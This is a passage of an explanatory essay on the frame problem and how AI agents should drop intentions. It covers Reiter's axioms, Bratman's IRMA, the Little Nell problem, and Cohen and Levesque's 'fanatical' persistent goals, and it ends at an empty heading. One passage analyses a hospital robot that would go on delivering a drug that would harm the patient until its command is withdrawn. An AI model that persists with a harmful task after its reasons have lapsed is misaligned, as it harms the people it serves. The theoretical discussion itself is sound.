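# The frame problem for intentions and the fanatical agent: when an agent should drop a goal

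## What are the frame problem and an intention?

The frame problem for intentions is the problem of saying which of an agent's intentions persist after an action or new information, and which lapse, without checking every one each time. It arises for any agent that plans ahead. For example, a delivery robot must keep its intention to deliver a parcel through many smaller steps, during which the recipient may move house, the parcel may burst, or the sender may no longer want it delivered. The robot's designer must decide which of these events end the intention. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who wrote the first formal theory of intention, described an agent that gives up a goal only when it believes the goal has been achieved or is impossible. They called this commitment "fanatical" because the agent carries on even when the goal has become pointless or harmful.

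The frame problem for intentions draws on two bodies of work. Since the 1960s, logicians in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to state concisely what an action leaves unchanged. Philosophers of action, especially Michael Bratman, have asked what an intention adds to a desire and why creatures with little time to think should have intentions at all.

### The frame problem in logic

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that decides what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a strategy will reach its goal. Their language, the situation calculus, describes the world as a series of situations, each the complete state of the universe at an instant. A fluent is a fact that can change from one situation to the next, such as whether it is raining in a particular place. In the notation that later became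 standard, do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. Since nobody can describe the whole universe, the programmer supplies some facts about the starting situation and rules about what each action changes, and the program deduces the rest.

McCarthy and Hayes found the frame problem while trying to prove that one person could start a conversation with another by looking up a telephone number and dialling it. They wrote down the premises that seemed necessary. The caller has a telephone and a phone book, the book lists the number, the other person is at home, looking up a listed number gives the caller the number, and dialling the number of someone who is at home starts a conversation. The conclusion did not follow because the premises did not rule out the telephone vanishing, or the other person going out, while the caller looked up the number. McCarthy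 and Hayes fixed the proof by adding a premise that looking up a number leaves these facts unchanged, which they admitted was "quite ad hoc".

A frame axiom states that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged. With n actions and m fluents, a programmer may have to write up to n × m of them, so a toy world of 10 actions and 20 fluents needs up to 200. The real number is close to this maximum because most actions affect very few fluents. If each of the 10 actions changes two fluents, the programmer still needs 180 frame axioms. Brachman and Levesque (2005) put the number at about 2 × n × m, or 400 here, which is the total if "if true, it stays true" and "if false, it stays false" are counted as separate statements. One of their examples is that electing a new Prime Minister of Canada does not change an object's colour.

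The obvious remedy is a general rule that everything stays as it was unless there is evidence to the contrary. Researchers call this the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot accommodate it, because the law has an open-ended list of exceptions and in classical logic a new premise can never remove a conclusion. For example, moving an object does not usually change its colour, but moving it into a pot of paint does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* recounts how logicians developed "non-monotonic" logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion, and found them easy to get wrong. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott used a short story about a shooting to show that a naive version yields conclusions nobody would accept.

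Another approach kept classical logic and changed what the programmer writes down. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* gives an example of the idea, which it credits to Andrew Haas. If a robot was holding an object before an action and is not holding it afterwards, then the action was putting the object down. This single statement implies that a robot holding an object will still be holding it after any other action.

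Raymond Reiter turned this into a general recipe in 1991. For each fluent F, the programmer collects all the conditions under which an action makes F true (written γ⁺) and all the conditions under which an action makes F false (written γ⁻). Reiter then assumes that the two collections are complete, and derives a single "successor state axiom" for the fluent. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque (2018), in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, give it in a form that, with the fluent's other arguments left out, reads:

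Poss(a, s) → [ F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ ( F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s) ) ]

Poss(a, s) means that action a is possible in situation s. After a possible action, the fluent holds if and only if either the action made it true, or it held before and the action did not make it false.

Bacchus and colleagues work out the axiom for the fluent "broken". Suppose that dropping a fragile object breaks it, that an exploding bomb breaks whatever is next to it, and that repairing an object undoes the damage. Then an object is broken after an action if and only if the action was dropping it and it was fragile, or the action was exploding a bomb next to it, or it was already broken and the action was not repairing it. So a broken vase is still broken after someone paints it, because painting is not a repair, and we don't need a separate axiom about painting and breakage.

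With one axiom per fluent, the toy world needs 20 axioms instead of up to 200. But if the programmer forgets a way that an object can break, the axiom will wrongly imply that the object stays whole. Bacchus and colleagues also exclude "state constraints", such as the rule that if one block is on another then the second is not on the first, because these can produce indirect effects that a list of direct effects leaves out. And the axiom is short only when few actions affect the fluent; *Situation Calculus by Term Rewriting* (2020) points out that it can become very long with thousands or millions of such actions. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the technical problem more or less solved, which seems right for a closed domain with known causes.

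### Which beliefs are worth re-examining?

The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor used the name "frame problem" for the broader problem of how a thinker knows which of its beliefs to reconsider when something happens. With Reiter's method, a programmer can write down the effects of actions once somebody knows what they are. But a thinker in the world has an enormous number of beliefs, and any event might give it reason to change some of them.

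A robot that fetches a cup from a cupboard must update its belief about where the cup is. It can keep its beliefs about the room temperature and the position of the teapot. But if a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too. The robot could check all its beliefs after each movement if it had only a few, but not if it had roughly as many as a person. Most AI programs in the logical tradition use what McDermott named the "sleeping dog" strategy, which is to update the beliefs affected by a change and leave the rest alone. This reduces computation, provided something has already identified the right beliefs to update.

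In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett illustrated the frame problem with three imaginary robots. Each has to rescue its spare battery, which sits on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The first robot, R1, pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this but hadn't inferred that moving the wagon would also move the bomb. The designers therefore build R1D1 to deduce the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The last robot, R2D1, can sort relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it runs out of time outside the door, still adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore.

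R2D1 fails because checking every belief for relevance takes as much work as the thinking it should replace. Dennett wants a system that actually ignores most of what it knows and picks the portion it uses without first surveying the whole. Assuming by default that an action changes nothing beyond its listed effects does not achieve this. It repeats R1's mistake, because the listed effects of pulling a wagon may not mention a bomb.

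Fodor argued that the frame problem is deep because there is no way to fix in advance what might be relevant. Any of a thinker's beliefs might bear on the consequences of an action, just as any observation might bear on a scientific theory. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Fast retrieval does not solve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but it remains a mystery how a thinker would work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant to the task.

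Some philosophers suspect that the frame problem is not new. James Fetzer, for example, held that it is a case of the problem of induction, the problem of justifying inferences about the future. Dennett seems to address this suspicion when he supposes that his robot R1D1 has perfect knowledge of the probability of every effect of its actions, including a probability of 0.997 that the bomb stays on the wagon as it moves. R1D1 still has to find that one item among all the others before the bomb goes off. A planning agent can therefore have justified expectations and still lack a way to find the right ones when it needs them.

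A more promising answer lowers the standard. People often overlook consequences of their actions, as beginners do at chess, and we still count them as thinking. If rationality allows for limited computing power, an agent may stop checking before it is sure that it has missed nothing important. Fodor objected that an appeal to human limits doesn't settle where the boundary should be. The objection is fair, and it turns a puzzle about knowledge into the design question of what a thinker with limited time should leave unexamined and what should make it look again. Bratman's theory of intention answers that question for decisions about what to do.

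### What an intention does

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman treated intention as a state of mind distinct from belief and desire. A person can reasonably want to spend Saturday at the library and also want to spend it at the beach, but she can't reasonably intend both, because an intention settles what to do. Bratman was mostly interested in intentions about the future, which are parts of larger plans.

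The argument for such states is that thinking takes time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, start from the agent of decision theory, who chooses whatever action has the highest expected utility given her beliefs and desires. An agent with unlimited computing power could perhaps redo that calculation at every instant, but a real agent needs time for it, and the longer she deliberates, the more likely it is that the world will change and undermine the assumptions she is deliberating from. The AI planning programs of the day had the same problem. They typically constructed a complete plan before execution began, as if the world would not change in the meantime, and even the modules for repairing a failed plan worked on that assumption.

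An intention saves time by keeping a question settled. Bratman and colleagues take the example of someone who plans to attend a meeting at a certain hour. Instead of surveying her whole situation in an unfocused way, she can work on the definite problem of how to get there in time. She can ignore any option that would keep her away, and plan the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be at the meeting. Bratman later summarizes the idea in *Rational Planning Agency*, saying that prior partial plans settle practical questions about the future, and so pose problems of means, filter the solutions and guide action.

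Intentions also matter when a plan fails. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) list keeping track of whether one is succeeding among the roles of intentions. Suppose that someone intends to read a certain book today, sets out to borrow it, and finds the library shut. She must drop the visit to the library, but her intention to read the book now lacks a means, so she looks for another and might try a bookshop. If the abandoned plan had served no larger intention, only the original desire would be left. In the account of Bratman and colleagues, that desire leads to fresh deliberation only if a suitable opportunity comes along.

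Plans can serve this purpose only if they meet three demands. They should be consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs, so that she could carry them all out if her beliefs were true. They should be means-end coherent, which means that as time passes, she must fill them in with as much detail as she thinks she needs to carry them out. They should also be stable, or fairly resistant to reconsideration, because a plan that she reopens every few minutes saves her no thinking.

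Plans should also be partial. An agent who cannot foresee the future gains little from working out distant details. She may leave stretches of the day open, or settle on an end and choose the means later. Someone who plans to buy a book, for example, can decide at the till whether to pay by card. Leaving such details open affects which plans conflict. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy the book with cash, but not with a plan simply to buy the book.

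An agent makes plans with incomplete knowledge, so she must be able to revise them. But plans are useless if she reconsiders them at every surprise. Bratman and colleagues designed an architecture to balance the stability of plans against the need to revise them.

### The IRMA loop

Their design belongs to the family of BDI architectures, which represent an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions separately. According to *Planning Agents*, the first BDI architecture to be implemented was PRS, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987. The 1988 design of Bratman and colleagues, usually called IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture), was a specification on paper. Besides beliefs, desires and intentions, it has a plan library, which stores recipes the agent could use. Knowing a recipe is a kind of belief, and the agent is committed only to plans it has adopted.

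The agent's reasoning runs in a loop:

1. **Proposing options.** A means-end reasoner takes each unfinished plan and suggests ways of completing it. An opportunity analyser suggests options of another sort, prompted by changes in the surroundings, such as an unexpected chance to satisfy a desire or a threat to avoid.
2. **Filtering.** A compatibility filter compares each option with the agent's existing plans. Compatible options go on to deliberation.
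3. **Overriding the filter.** Alongside the filter runs a cheap test for conditions that warrant an interruption. If an incompatible option meets one of them, it goes to deliberation after all, and the intention it conflicts with comes up for reconsideration.
4. **Deliberating.** The agent weighs the options that have got this far against one another. The result is an intention, which joins its plans.
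5. **Acting.** The agent carries out what its plans call for, perceives what has happened, updates its beliefs and begins again.

The filter is only useful if it takes much less computation than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggest that it might check only whether an option overlaps in time and place with something the agent already intends, which a computer can do efficiently in an important class of cases. They accept that a filter may be good enough even if it is "leaky" and lets some incompatible options through, or "clogged" and blocks some compatible ones.

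An override makes the agent reconsider its intention, but the agent may well keep it after deliberating. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when an incompatible option triggers the override, and bold when it does not. They use a repair robot named Rosie to show that each can be a mistake. Rosie sets out to mend a computer terminal with a dead screen, and brings a new picture tube. On arrival she finds that someone has turned the contrast down. Because she is cautious, she reconsiders, turns it up and saves an expensive part. In another version, the old tube can be repaired. Rosie makes a complicated comparison of repair and replacement and chooses repair, which is slightly better, but the comparison takes so long that she would have done better to fit the new tube and go on to her next job.

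Boldness, too, can be right or wrong. Suppose that Rosie finds a spare tube of a different type at the site and ignores it. If the spare is worse than the one she brought, she has lost nothing. If it is slightly better, she should have compared the two if that would have been quick, but she was right to carry on with the inferior tube if comparing them would have kept her from important work. Bratman and colleagues insist that a well-designed agent should not be criticized for ending up with the inferior tube in that case.

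No setting of the override avoids every such mistake. If a designer makes Rosie less ready to reconsider, she will waste less time on fruitless comparisons but miss some worthwhile improvements, and making her more ready to reconsider has the opposite effect. Bratman and colleagues also argue against hoping for perfection. If an agent deliberated about an incompatible option only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change of plan, it might as well skip the deliberation and adopt the new option whenever it felt the urge to deliberate, since the urge alone would show that the change was worthwhile. The realistic aim is an override that does well on balance in the agent's environment, and finding one is left to later research on particular rules.

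Bratman and colleagues explain much less about how the design should handle an intention when the beliefs supporting it no longer hold but no rival option has appeared. They accept that an agent must sometimes give up a plan because it no longer believes it can carry out the plan, and they list the monitoring of prior plans "in light of changes in belief" among the problems still to solve. An agent with many plans and a steady stream of new beliefs cannot compare every plan with every belief, so it has the same difficulty with its intentions that Dennett's robots had with their facts.

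## Why do intentions have a frame problem too?

A planning agent needs rules for what happens to its intentions after each action or piece of news, just as it needs rules for facts. An invented example shows what these rules have to cover. A hospital robot intends to get a drug to Room 12 by noon. On the way, it learns one of four things:

- (a) The drug has arrived, because a nurse has already brought some.
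- (b) Every route to Room 12 is impassable.
- (c) The patient in Room 12 has gone home.
- (d) A doctor has withdrawn the prescription because the drug would harm the patient.

The robot should stop in all four cases. To decide this in (a) and (b), it only needs to know that the goal already holds or cannot be reached. In (c) and (d), it could still get the drug to Room 12 by noon, but it no longer has a good reason to.

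### Three parts of the problem

The designer first has to represent which intentions an action leaves in place. When the robot turns a corner, it should keep its intentions to deliver the drug, collect the laundry, and recharge. Writing a separate rule for every pair of an action and an intention would bring back the n × m frame axioms. The logicians' solutions for facts also work for intentions. Blount (2013), in *An Architecture for Intentional Agents*, models an agent together with its surroundings, so each state includes what the agent intends as well as where things are. An intention then persists by the same law of inertia as any other fluent, until something ends it. Other logicians have written successor state axioms for goals. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (2022) uses a version in which goals change when the agent's knowledge changes or when the agent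 adopts or drops a goal.

A good representation also distinguishes an intention that has ended from one the agent should never have had. McDermott (1982), in *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans*, admitted that his earlier problem-solving program, NASL, could not do this because it erased the task from its database in both cases. A robot using such a database would end up with the same empty record whether it had finished a delivery or set out on one nobody ordered.

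The agent must also find, among its many intentions, the few that a piece of news affects. Suppose the hospital robot has 40 deliveries to make and receives 500 messages in a morning. Comparing every message with every delivery would take 20,000 comparisons, nearly all of them pointless. Each comparison may also need some inference. The message that a certain patient has gone home might not mention a drug, a room or a delivery. The robot has to work out that the patient was in Room 12, that the drug it is due to deliver there was for her, and that she won't be there to take it. Since almost any news could matter through a chain of inferences like this, this is the philosophers' wider frame problem again, with intentions in place of beliefs. The filter in IRMA gives little help, because it compares new options with existing plans, and a patient going home is not something the robot could choose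 to do.

Finally, someone must decide what counts as a reason to drop an intention. Even if the robot immediately identifies message (d) as being about its delivery, it still needs a rule that makes a withdrawn prescription a reason to stop. It also needs to carry on after messages that are about the delivery but give no reason to stop, such as news that the patient is asleep.

Blount's dissertation shows how easily a design can leave this decision to somebody else. An agent called Bob intends to meet his colleague John because Bob's boss has asked him to. If John walks towards him and they meet early, Bob stops. If John moves to a room further away, Bob sees that his plan will fail and makes a new one. If the boss withdraws the request, Bob gives up the goal. But none of Blount's seven scenarios covers a meeting that becomes pointless while the boss says nothing. In that case Bob would need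 his own standard for when a meeting is no longer worth having.

"Frame problem for intentions" does not seem to be an established term. Researchers discuss the problem under other names, and mostly one part at a time. Leask, in *GROVE*, uses the common name "intention revision" and describes its purpose as keeping an agent's intentions consistent with its beliefs and with one another, while also taking account of how good the intentions are. Consistency alone would not be enough for the hospital robot, because it can consistently believe that Room 12 is empty and intend to take a drug there. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) perhaps comes closest to the phrase when it notes that adding goals to a database of beliefs and intentions can make the frame problem more pressing. But the difficulty there concerns the facts the agent expects its actions to bring about, not the reasons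 for having the intentions. Those facts stay in the database until the expected result of a later intention contradicts them.

### How intentions differ from beliefs

The law of inertia can make both beliefs and intentions persist by default, but the default is justified differently for each. A belief about a changeable fact persists because the agent presumes that the fact hasn't changed. Thomason's working draft *Desires and Defaults* (2010) gives the example of a porch light. Someone who last saw the light on has a reason to believe that it is still on. If she has since asked her fairly reliable daughter to turn it off, she should believe that it is off. Both reasons are evidence about the light, and she could find out whether it is on by going outside to look.

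An intention persists because the agent has settled what to do. The robot's intention to deliver the drug does not describe the hospital, so it cannot become false as a belief about the light can. Suppose the patient in Room 12 goes home. The robot should stop if the drug was for her alone, but carry on if it was for the room's emergency cupboard. The event and the robot's goal are the same in both cases and only the purpose of the delivery differs, so no fact about the world alone determines when the robot should drop the intention.

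The robot could store the purpose of the delivery with everything else it knows, and this would often be a sensible design. But someone would still have to choose which purposes to store, and how far a purpose must weaken before the robot gives up. In Reiter's axiom for the fluent "broken", a programmer can fill in γ⁻, the conditions that make the fluent false, by finding out what mends a vase. For the fluent "intends to deliver the drug", the programmer has to decide when a robot ought to stop delivering drugs.

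In formal theories of agents, the designer can choose how intentions persist. For example, in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff obtain different types of rational agent by imposing different conditions on the persistence of beliefs, goals and intentions. Designers would have less room for such variety if the persistence of an intention followed from how the world works.

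Thomason points out in his draft that a standard AI planning program receives its goals as part of the problem and never discards one as unworthy. People often do discard goals. Thomason's example is a traveller who works through the costs and timetable of a long-awaited holiday, finds that it would be too expensive and involve too much travelling, and decides to visit fewer places. A conventional planner would try to fit in every place on the original list.

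### Little Nell

McDermott showed that an agent can abandon a goal just when it has found a way to achieve it, if it drops an intention as soon as it believes the goal will come about. A designer might choose this rule to avoid stubborn agents, since there is no point in working for something that is going to happen.

In his example, a villain has tied a woman named Nell to a railway track, and a train is coming. A problem-solving program called Dudley has a rule that it must move Nell if the train is going to hit her. It finds a plan that will get it there in time and adds to its model of the world that it will carry out the plan. A separate component keeps the model consistent by deleting plans that are no longer necessary. This component now detects that the train is not going to hit Nell, and it deletes the plan because the danger was the plan's only justification. But without the plan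 the train is going to hit Nell, so the danger returns to the model and the process starts again.

The program might repeat this forever, or it might stop at the wrong moment and conclude that Nell is safe even if Dudley does nothing. McDermott argued that no implementation could do the right thing, because the underlying logic did not specify what the right thing was. It could not express that the train will hit Nell *unless* Dudley saves her.

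*The Little Nell Problem* (Thomason 2016) retells the story with a "resolute" agent, one who is confident that he will achieve whatever he intends and believes he can achieve. Dudley forms the intention to rescue Nell and therefore believes that he will. A moment later he reviews his plans, concludes that Nell will be safe, and drops the intention as pointless, so the train hits her.

Thomason traces the failure to a conflict between two reasonable principles. One is that an agent who intends to bring about a goal believes that the goal will come about. This follows because intending something involves believing that one will act on the intention, and someone who has made a plan rationally is confident that it will work. An agent relies on this belief when it fits other plans around an intention, as with the meeting in Bratman and colleagues' example. Designing an agent without such confidence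 would rescue Nell, but it would make this kind of planning harder.

The other principle is that an agent should drop an intention when circumstances make it unreasonable to continue. Thomason lists seven such conditions, and the table pairs each with a case for the hospital robot.

| Thomason's condition for dropping an intention | Case for the hospital robot |
|---|---|
| (i) The goal has come about. | The drug is already in Room 12, as in (a). |
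| (ii) The agent judges the goal impossible. | Every route is impassable, as in (b). |
| (iii) A new opportunity makes a competing goal preferable. | A surgeon urgently needs blood, and the robot is next to the blood bank. |
| (iv) New information removes the reason for wanting the goal. | The patient has gone home, as in (c). |
| (v) The agent cannot achieve the goal without sacrificing a more important one. | The drug would harm the patient, as in (d). |
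| (vi) The agent loses a belief that crucially supports the intention. | The robot discovers that it may have collected the wrong drug. |
| (vii) The goal will come about anyway, so the agent's effort is unnecessary. | A nurse is on her way to Room 12 with the same drug. |

Some cases fit more than one condition. When the doctor withdraws the prescription, the robot loses its reason to make the delivery and gains a reason not to. The list is more useful as a set of grounds for dropping a goal than as a procedure. Condition (iii) sets no threshold for how much better a competing goal must be, and an agent that switched goals for every slight gain would lose the stability that makes intentions worth having.

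Little Nell concerns condition (vii). Thomason supports the condition with the case of Alex, who expects to have no beer for the weekend and intends to buy some. If Alex finds beer at the back of his refrigerator, or a visiting friend promises to bring some, he can reasonably drop the intention. Similarly, the Allies dropped their intention to invade the Japanese home islands in 1945 as soon as Japan offered to surrender. Dudley mistakenly uses an oversimplified version of this condition. He and Alex both believe that their goals will come about, but Dudley believes it only because he intends to act. A satisfactory rule must therefore let Alex drop his intention but require Dudley to keep his.

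### Proposed solutions

Andrew Haas proposed a solution in 1985 that changes Dudley's reason for acting. As Thomason describes it, Dudley's reason is the belief that the train *might* hit Nell, meaning that it hits her in at least one possible future. Once Dudley forms his plan, he believes that the train will not hit Nell, but he still believes that it might, so he still has his reason to act and carries on.

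Thomason objects that Haas's rule makes Alex carry on as well. There is always a remote possibility that the friend will forget the beer, so Alex never loses his reason to buy some. Thomason also argues that if mere possibilities counted as reasons, agents would have far too many. An investor would have a reason to buy a share because it might go up and a reason to sell it because it might go down. If the villain were going to toss a coin to decide whether to tie Nell to the tracks or throw her in the river, Dudley would have to adopt contradictory goals.

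The objection about Alex seems decisive against the rule as Thomason states it. The objection about the coin is less damaging, since Dudley could wait for the result or plan for each outcome. Thomason allows that Haas might treat the two possibilities as conflicting reasons rather than conflicting goals. But Haas would then need to explain how an agent weighs such reasons, and the original proposal was attractive largely because it needed no such explanation.

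Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, set out to state explicitly when an agent can drop its goals. Their solution to Little Nell follows from their idea of a persistent goal, which an agent keeps until it believes the goal achieved or impossible. Thomason applies this to the case where Dudley can rescue Nell only once. While Dudley is on his way, he believes that Nell will be safe and that he can save her, but not that he has already saved her. Neither condition for dropping the goal applies, so he continues to the tracks.

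This handles the Nell case, but it makes agents persist too long in other cases. Alex would still go to the shop after his friend promised to bring beer, because the promise neither puts beer in his house nor makes it impossible to buy any. Thomason thinks persistent goals do not plausibly cover conditions (iii) to (vii). He counts only two ways in which Cohen and Levesque let an agent drop an intention, but they also define a relativised commitment, which the agent may drop when it no longer believes a stated background condition. His criticism is still right about the basic persistent goal.

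Thomason suggests that such persistence may suit robots that act as intelligent servants and receive their main goals as commands, whereas agents that form their own goals need more flexibility. The hospital robot is such a servant, but in case (d) it would deliver a harmful drug unless somebody also cancelled the command. So persistence is safe in these robots only if the people giving the commands reliably withdraw them in time.

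Thomason's own solution goes back to McDermott's "unless". He wants a rule based on what would happen if the agent did not act, and he tries three versions:

1. **Drop the intention if the goal would come about even if you did nothing.** This is how people naturally put it, but it is unclear whether an agent can do nothing. Suppose that Dudley's only alternative to rescuing Nell is to cook breakfast. He needs to know what would happen to Nell if he cooked breakfast, and cooking breakfast is not doing nothing.
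2. **Drop the intention if the goal would come about even if you did not act on your present plan.** This is too specific. Suppose that Dudley has chosen one of two equally good routes to the tracks. If he did not take that route he would take the other, and Nell would still be safe. But this is no reason to abandon his plan.
3. **Drop the intention if the goal would come about even if you did not act on any plan to achieve it.** Thomason adopts this version. Alex can stop, because his friend will bring beer whether or not he tries to get any. Dudley must go, because nobody will save Nell if he acts on none of his plans to save her.

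According to Thomason, McDermott gave no formal solution, apparently because he could not see how to implement one. But McDermott's paper contains a good deal of the answer. It defines a "chronicle" as a complete possible history of the universe, and it defines a relation between two events, "occur-if-not", which is close to the ordinary word "unless". Using hap(ch, e) to mean that event e happens in chronicle ch, the relation holds between e₁ and e₂ if and only if:

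∀ch [ ¬hap(ch, e₁) → hap(ch, e₂) ] ∧ ∃ch hap(ch, e₂) ∧ ∃ch ¬hap(ch, e₂)

If e₁ is Dudley moving Nell and e₂ is the train hitting her, this means that the train hits her in every possible history in which Dudley doesn't move her, and that the collision is possible but not inevitable. The first requirement is too strict if taken literally, because the train breaks down in some possible history. McDermott recognised a similar problem with his definition of preventing an event. He hoped that non-monotonic reasoning would solve it, and conceded that his analysis did not account for probabilities.

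Near the end of the paper, McDermott also sketches how a program could handle Little Nell. The program keeps partial descriptions of two groups of futures, those in which Dudley moves Nell and those in which he does not. It records the collision in the second group as the justification for Dudley's task. Dudley does not expect any of those futures to happen, but the collision in them still justifies the task. Suppose he then learns that another man, Dick Daring, is planning to free Nell in two minutes. Nell is now safe even in the futures where Dudley does nothing, so the task loses its justification and the program drops it. The sketch gives the right answer whether or not Dudley is Nell's only hope. It contains the main idea of Thomason's rule, which came more than thirty years later, but not his careful choice between the three versions.

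Thomason thinks his rule would add little to the work of a well-designed planning agent. Such an agent usually has other plans for the same period. Before he heard about Nell, Dudley might have intended to make breakfast, eat it, wash the dishes and read a novel. To find out whether the rescue is necessary, he only has to work out what would happen to Nell if he spent the morning that way.

Alternatively, the agent could store its reasons for its beliefs about the future and check whether its belief that the goal will come about depends on any belief about its own intended actions. If the hospital robot expects the drug to reach Room 12 because the robot itself is carrying it, the robot should continue. If it expects this because a nurse is carrying the same drug, it can stop. Stored reasons also help the agent find the intentions that new information affects, since it can follow the record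 from a dropped belief to whatever depends on it. But this works only for reasons that somebody has recorded. If the robot's database does not link the delivery to the prescription, deleting the prescription will not remove the intention to deliver the drug.

The rule gives no stable answer when two agents rely on each other. Suppose that Dudley and Dick each sincerely promise to rescue Nell if the other does not, and cannot communicate afterwards. If each relies on the other's promise, each concludes that Nell will be safe without him, and neither goes. If each anticipates that the other will reason this way, each expects the other to stay at home, and both go. Each further step of this reasoning switches the outcome between both going and both staying.

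Thomason does not count this against his account, because he thinks that common sense gives no answer either. This seems too generous to the rule. Two rescuers might get in each other's way, but if neither comes, Nell dies, so it is fairly clear that both should go. The rule does not give this answer because it depends only on whether the agent believes the goal would come about, not on how bad it would be if that belief were wrong. For the same reason, it gives the agent no reason to be more careful about Nell's life than about Alex's beer. Thomason mentions using probabilities instead of beliefs and notes that this would be hard to reconcile with means-end reasoning, but he does not pursue it because he thinks it has no direct bearing on Little Nell.

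Even where Thomason's rule works well, it covers only condition (vii), which concerns goals that will come about anyway. Suppose the doctor has withdrawn the prescription and nobody else is bringing the drug. The drug will not reach Room 12 unless the hospital robot acts on some plan to deliver it, so the robot's effort is necessary for its goal and the rule gives it no reason to stop. The same is true when the patient has gone home. Thomason's list includes conditions that fit both cases, but he gives no worked-out rule for them.

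## How did the first formal theory of intention describe a fanatical agent?

Cohen and Levesque published a first version of their theory in 1987 and the full version in 1990. They meant it both as a specification for artificial agents and as an approximation to a theory of human action. They defined intention in stages from the more basic notions of belief, choice, action and time, and the fanatical agent appears at the stage where they define commitment.

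### Beliefs and choices

In this theory, a possible world is a complete course of events, running from the past into the future along a single line. An agent's "belief worlds" at any moment are the worlds compatible with everything it believes at that moment. The agent believes a proposition if it is true in all of them. For example, the hospital robot believes that the lift is working if the lift works in all its belief worlds. If the lift works in some but not others, the robot has no opinion about whether it is working.

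The agent also chooses some worlds, and a proposition is a goal if it is true in all of them. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, a master's thesis that explains and amends the logic, gives a constraint called realism, which requires every chosen world to be a belief world. Realism separates goals from wishes, because an agent cannot choose a world that its beliefs rule out. But it also turns everything the agent believes into a goal. If the robot believes that Room 12 has a door, the room has a door in every world it could choose.

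Cohen and Levesque therefore define a narrower notion, the achievement goal. An agent has p as an achievement goal if it believes that p is false now and if p becomes true later in all its chosen worlds. The door of Room 12 no longer counts as a goal, because the door is already there.

Defining belief in this way gives the agent unlimited powers of inference, since whatever follows from its beliefs is also true in all its belief worlds. When the robot learns that a patient has gone home, it instantly believes everything this implies about its 40 deliveries. The theory therefore leaves out the search for implications that defeated Dennett's robot R2D1, and deals only with what should count as a reason to drop a goal. A real program has limited powers of inference, so when Creel wrote one based on the theory, he had to attach a cost to each fact to stop the inferences from multiplying forever.

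### The persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque define commitment as a persistent goal. In Creel's notation, agent x has a persistent goal p, written (P-GOAL x p), if and only if three clauses are true:

- **(GOAL x (LATER p))** means that in all the agent's chosen worlds, p is false now and becomes true at some later time.
- **(BEL x ¬p)** means that the agent believes p is false now. Together with the first clause, this makes p an achievement goal.
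- **(BEFORE ((BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p)) ¬(GOAL x (LATER p)))** means that if the agent ever stops having the goal, it must by then have come to believe either that p is true or that p will always be false. The symbol □ means "always from now on".

The last clause only limits when the agent may drop the goal, but realism ensures that the agent does drop it once it has one of these beliefs. Suppose the robot comes to believe that the drug has arrived. The drug has then arrived in all its belief worlds, and therefore in all its chosen worlds. To have the goal, the robot would need the drug to have yet to arrive in those worlds, so it no longer has the goal. If the robot instead believes that the drug will never arrive, the drug arrives in none of its chosen worlds, so it cannot have the goal in that case either.

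Examining an agent's mind today is not enough to determine whether it has a persistent goal, because the BEFORE clause concerns what the agent will do later. If the robot gives up tomorrow on a whim, its goal was not persistent today. Creel notes that an agent may therefore be mistaken about its own commitments. The theory claims that intentions are persistent, but not that every goal is. Herzig and Longin's *C&L intention revisited* later reworked the theory in a simpler logic to identify the conditions under which achievement goals persist.

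An intention is a persistent goal about the agent's own conduct. For an intention to perform an action a, the definition is:

(INTEND₁ x a) ≡ (P-GOAL x [DONE x (BEL x (HAPPENS a))?; a])

The question mark stands for a test that succeeds if the proposition before it is true at that moment, and the semicolon means "followed by". So the agent is committed to having done a immediately after believing that it was about to do a. Without this belief requirement, a robot that meant to press a lift button would fulfil its intention if it accidentally fell against the button.

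The definition of intending an outcome p is similar. The agent is committed to having done something that resulted in p. Beforehand, it must have believed that some action of its own would result in p and accepted that the action it took might be the one. Cohen and Levesque use a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm to show why these conditions matter. A man intends to kill his uncle. While driving to his uncle's house, he is so agitated that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead and killed him, but he did not carry out his intention.

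Persistence gives the theory several of the properties that Bratman wanted. An online introduction from 1994, *Cohen and Levesque*, lists seven, including that agents keep track of whether they are succeeding and tend to try again after a failure. An agent with a persistent goal tends to try again because a failed attempt leaves p false but does not usually make it impossible. If the robot finds the pharmacy closed for ten minutes, it keeps its goal and has to try again.

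Agents also need not intend every side effect they foresee. Suppose the robot believes that its wheels will mark the floor of Room 12. The floor has marks in every world where the robot makes the delivery, so marking the floor is a goal in the weak sense. But it need not be a persistent goal. The floor may already have marks, which leaves the robot nothing to achieve. The robot may also learn that its new wheels leave no marks, and so lose the goal without having achieved it or found it impossible. Creel reports that Cohen and Levesque admitted this solution is imperfect.

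### The hospital robot as a fanatic

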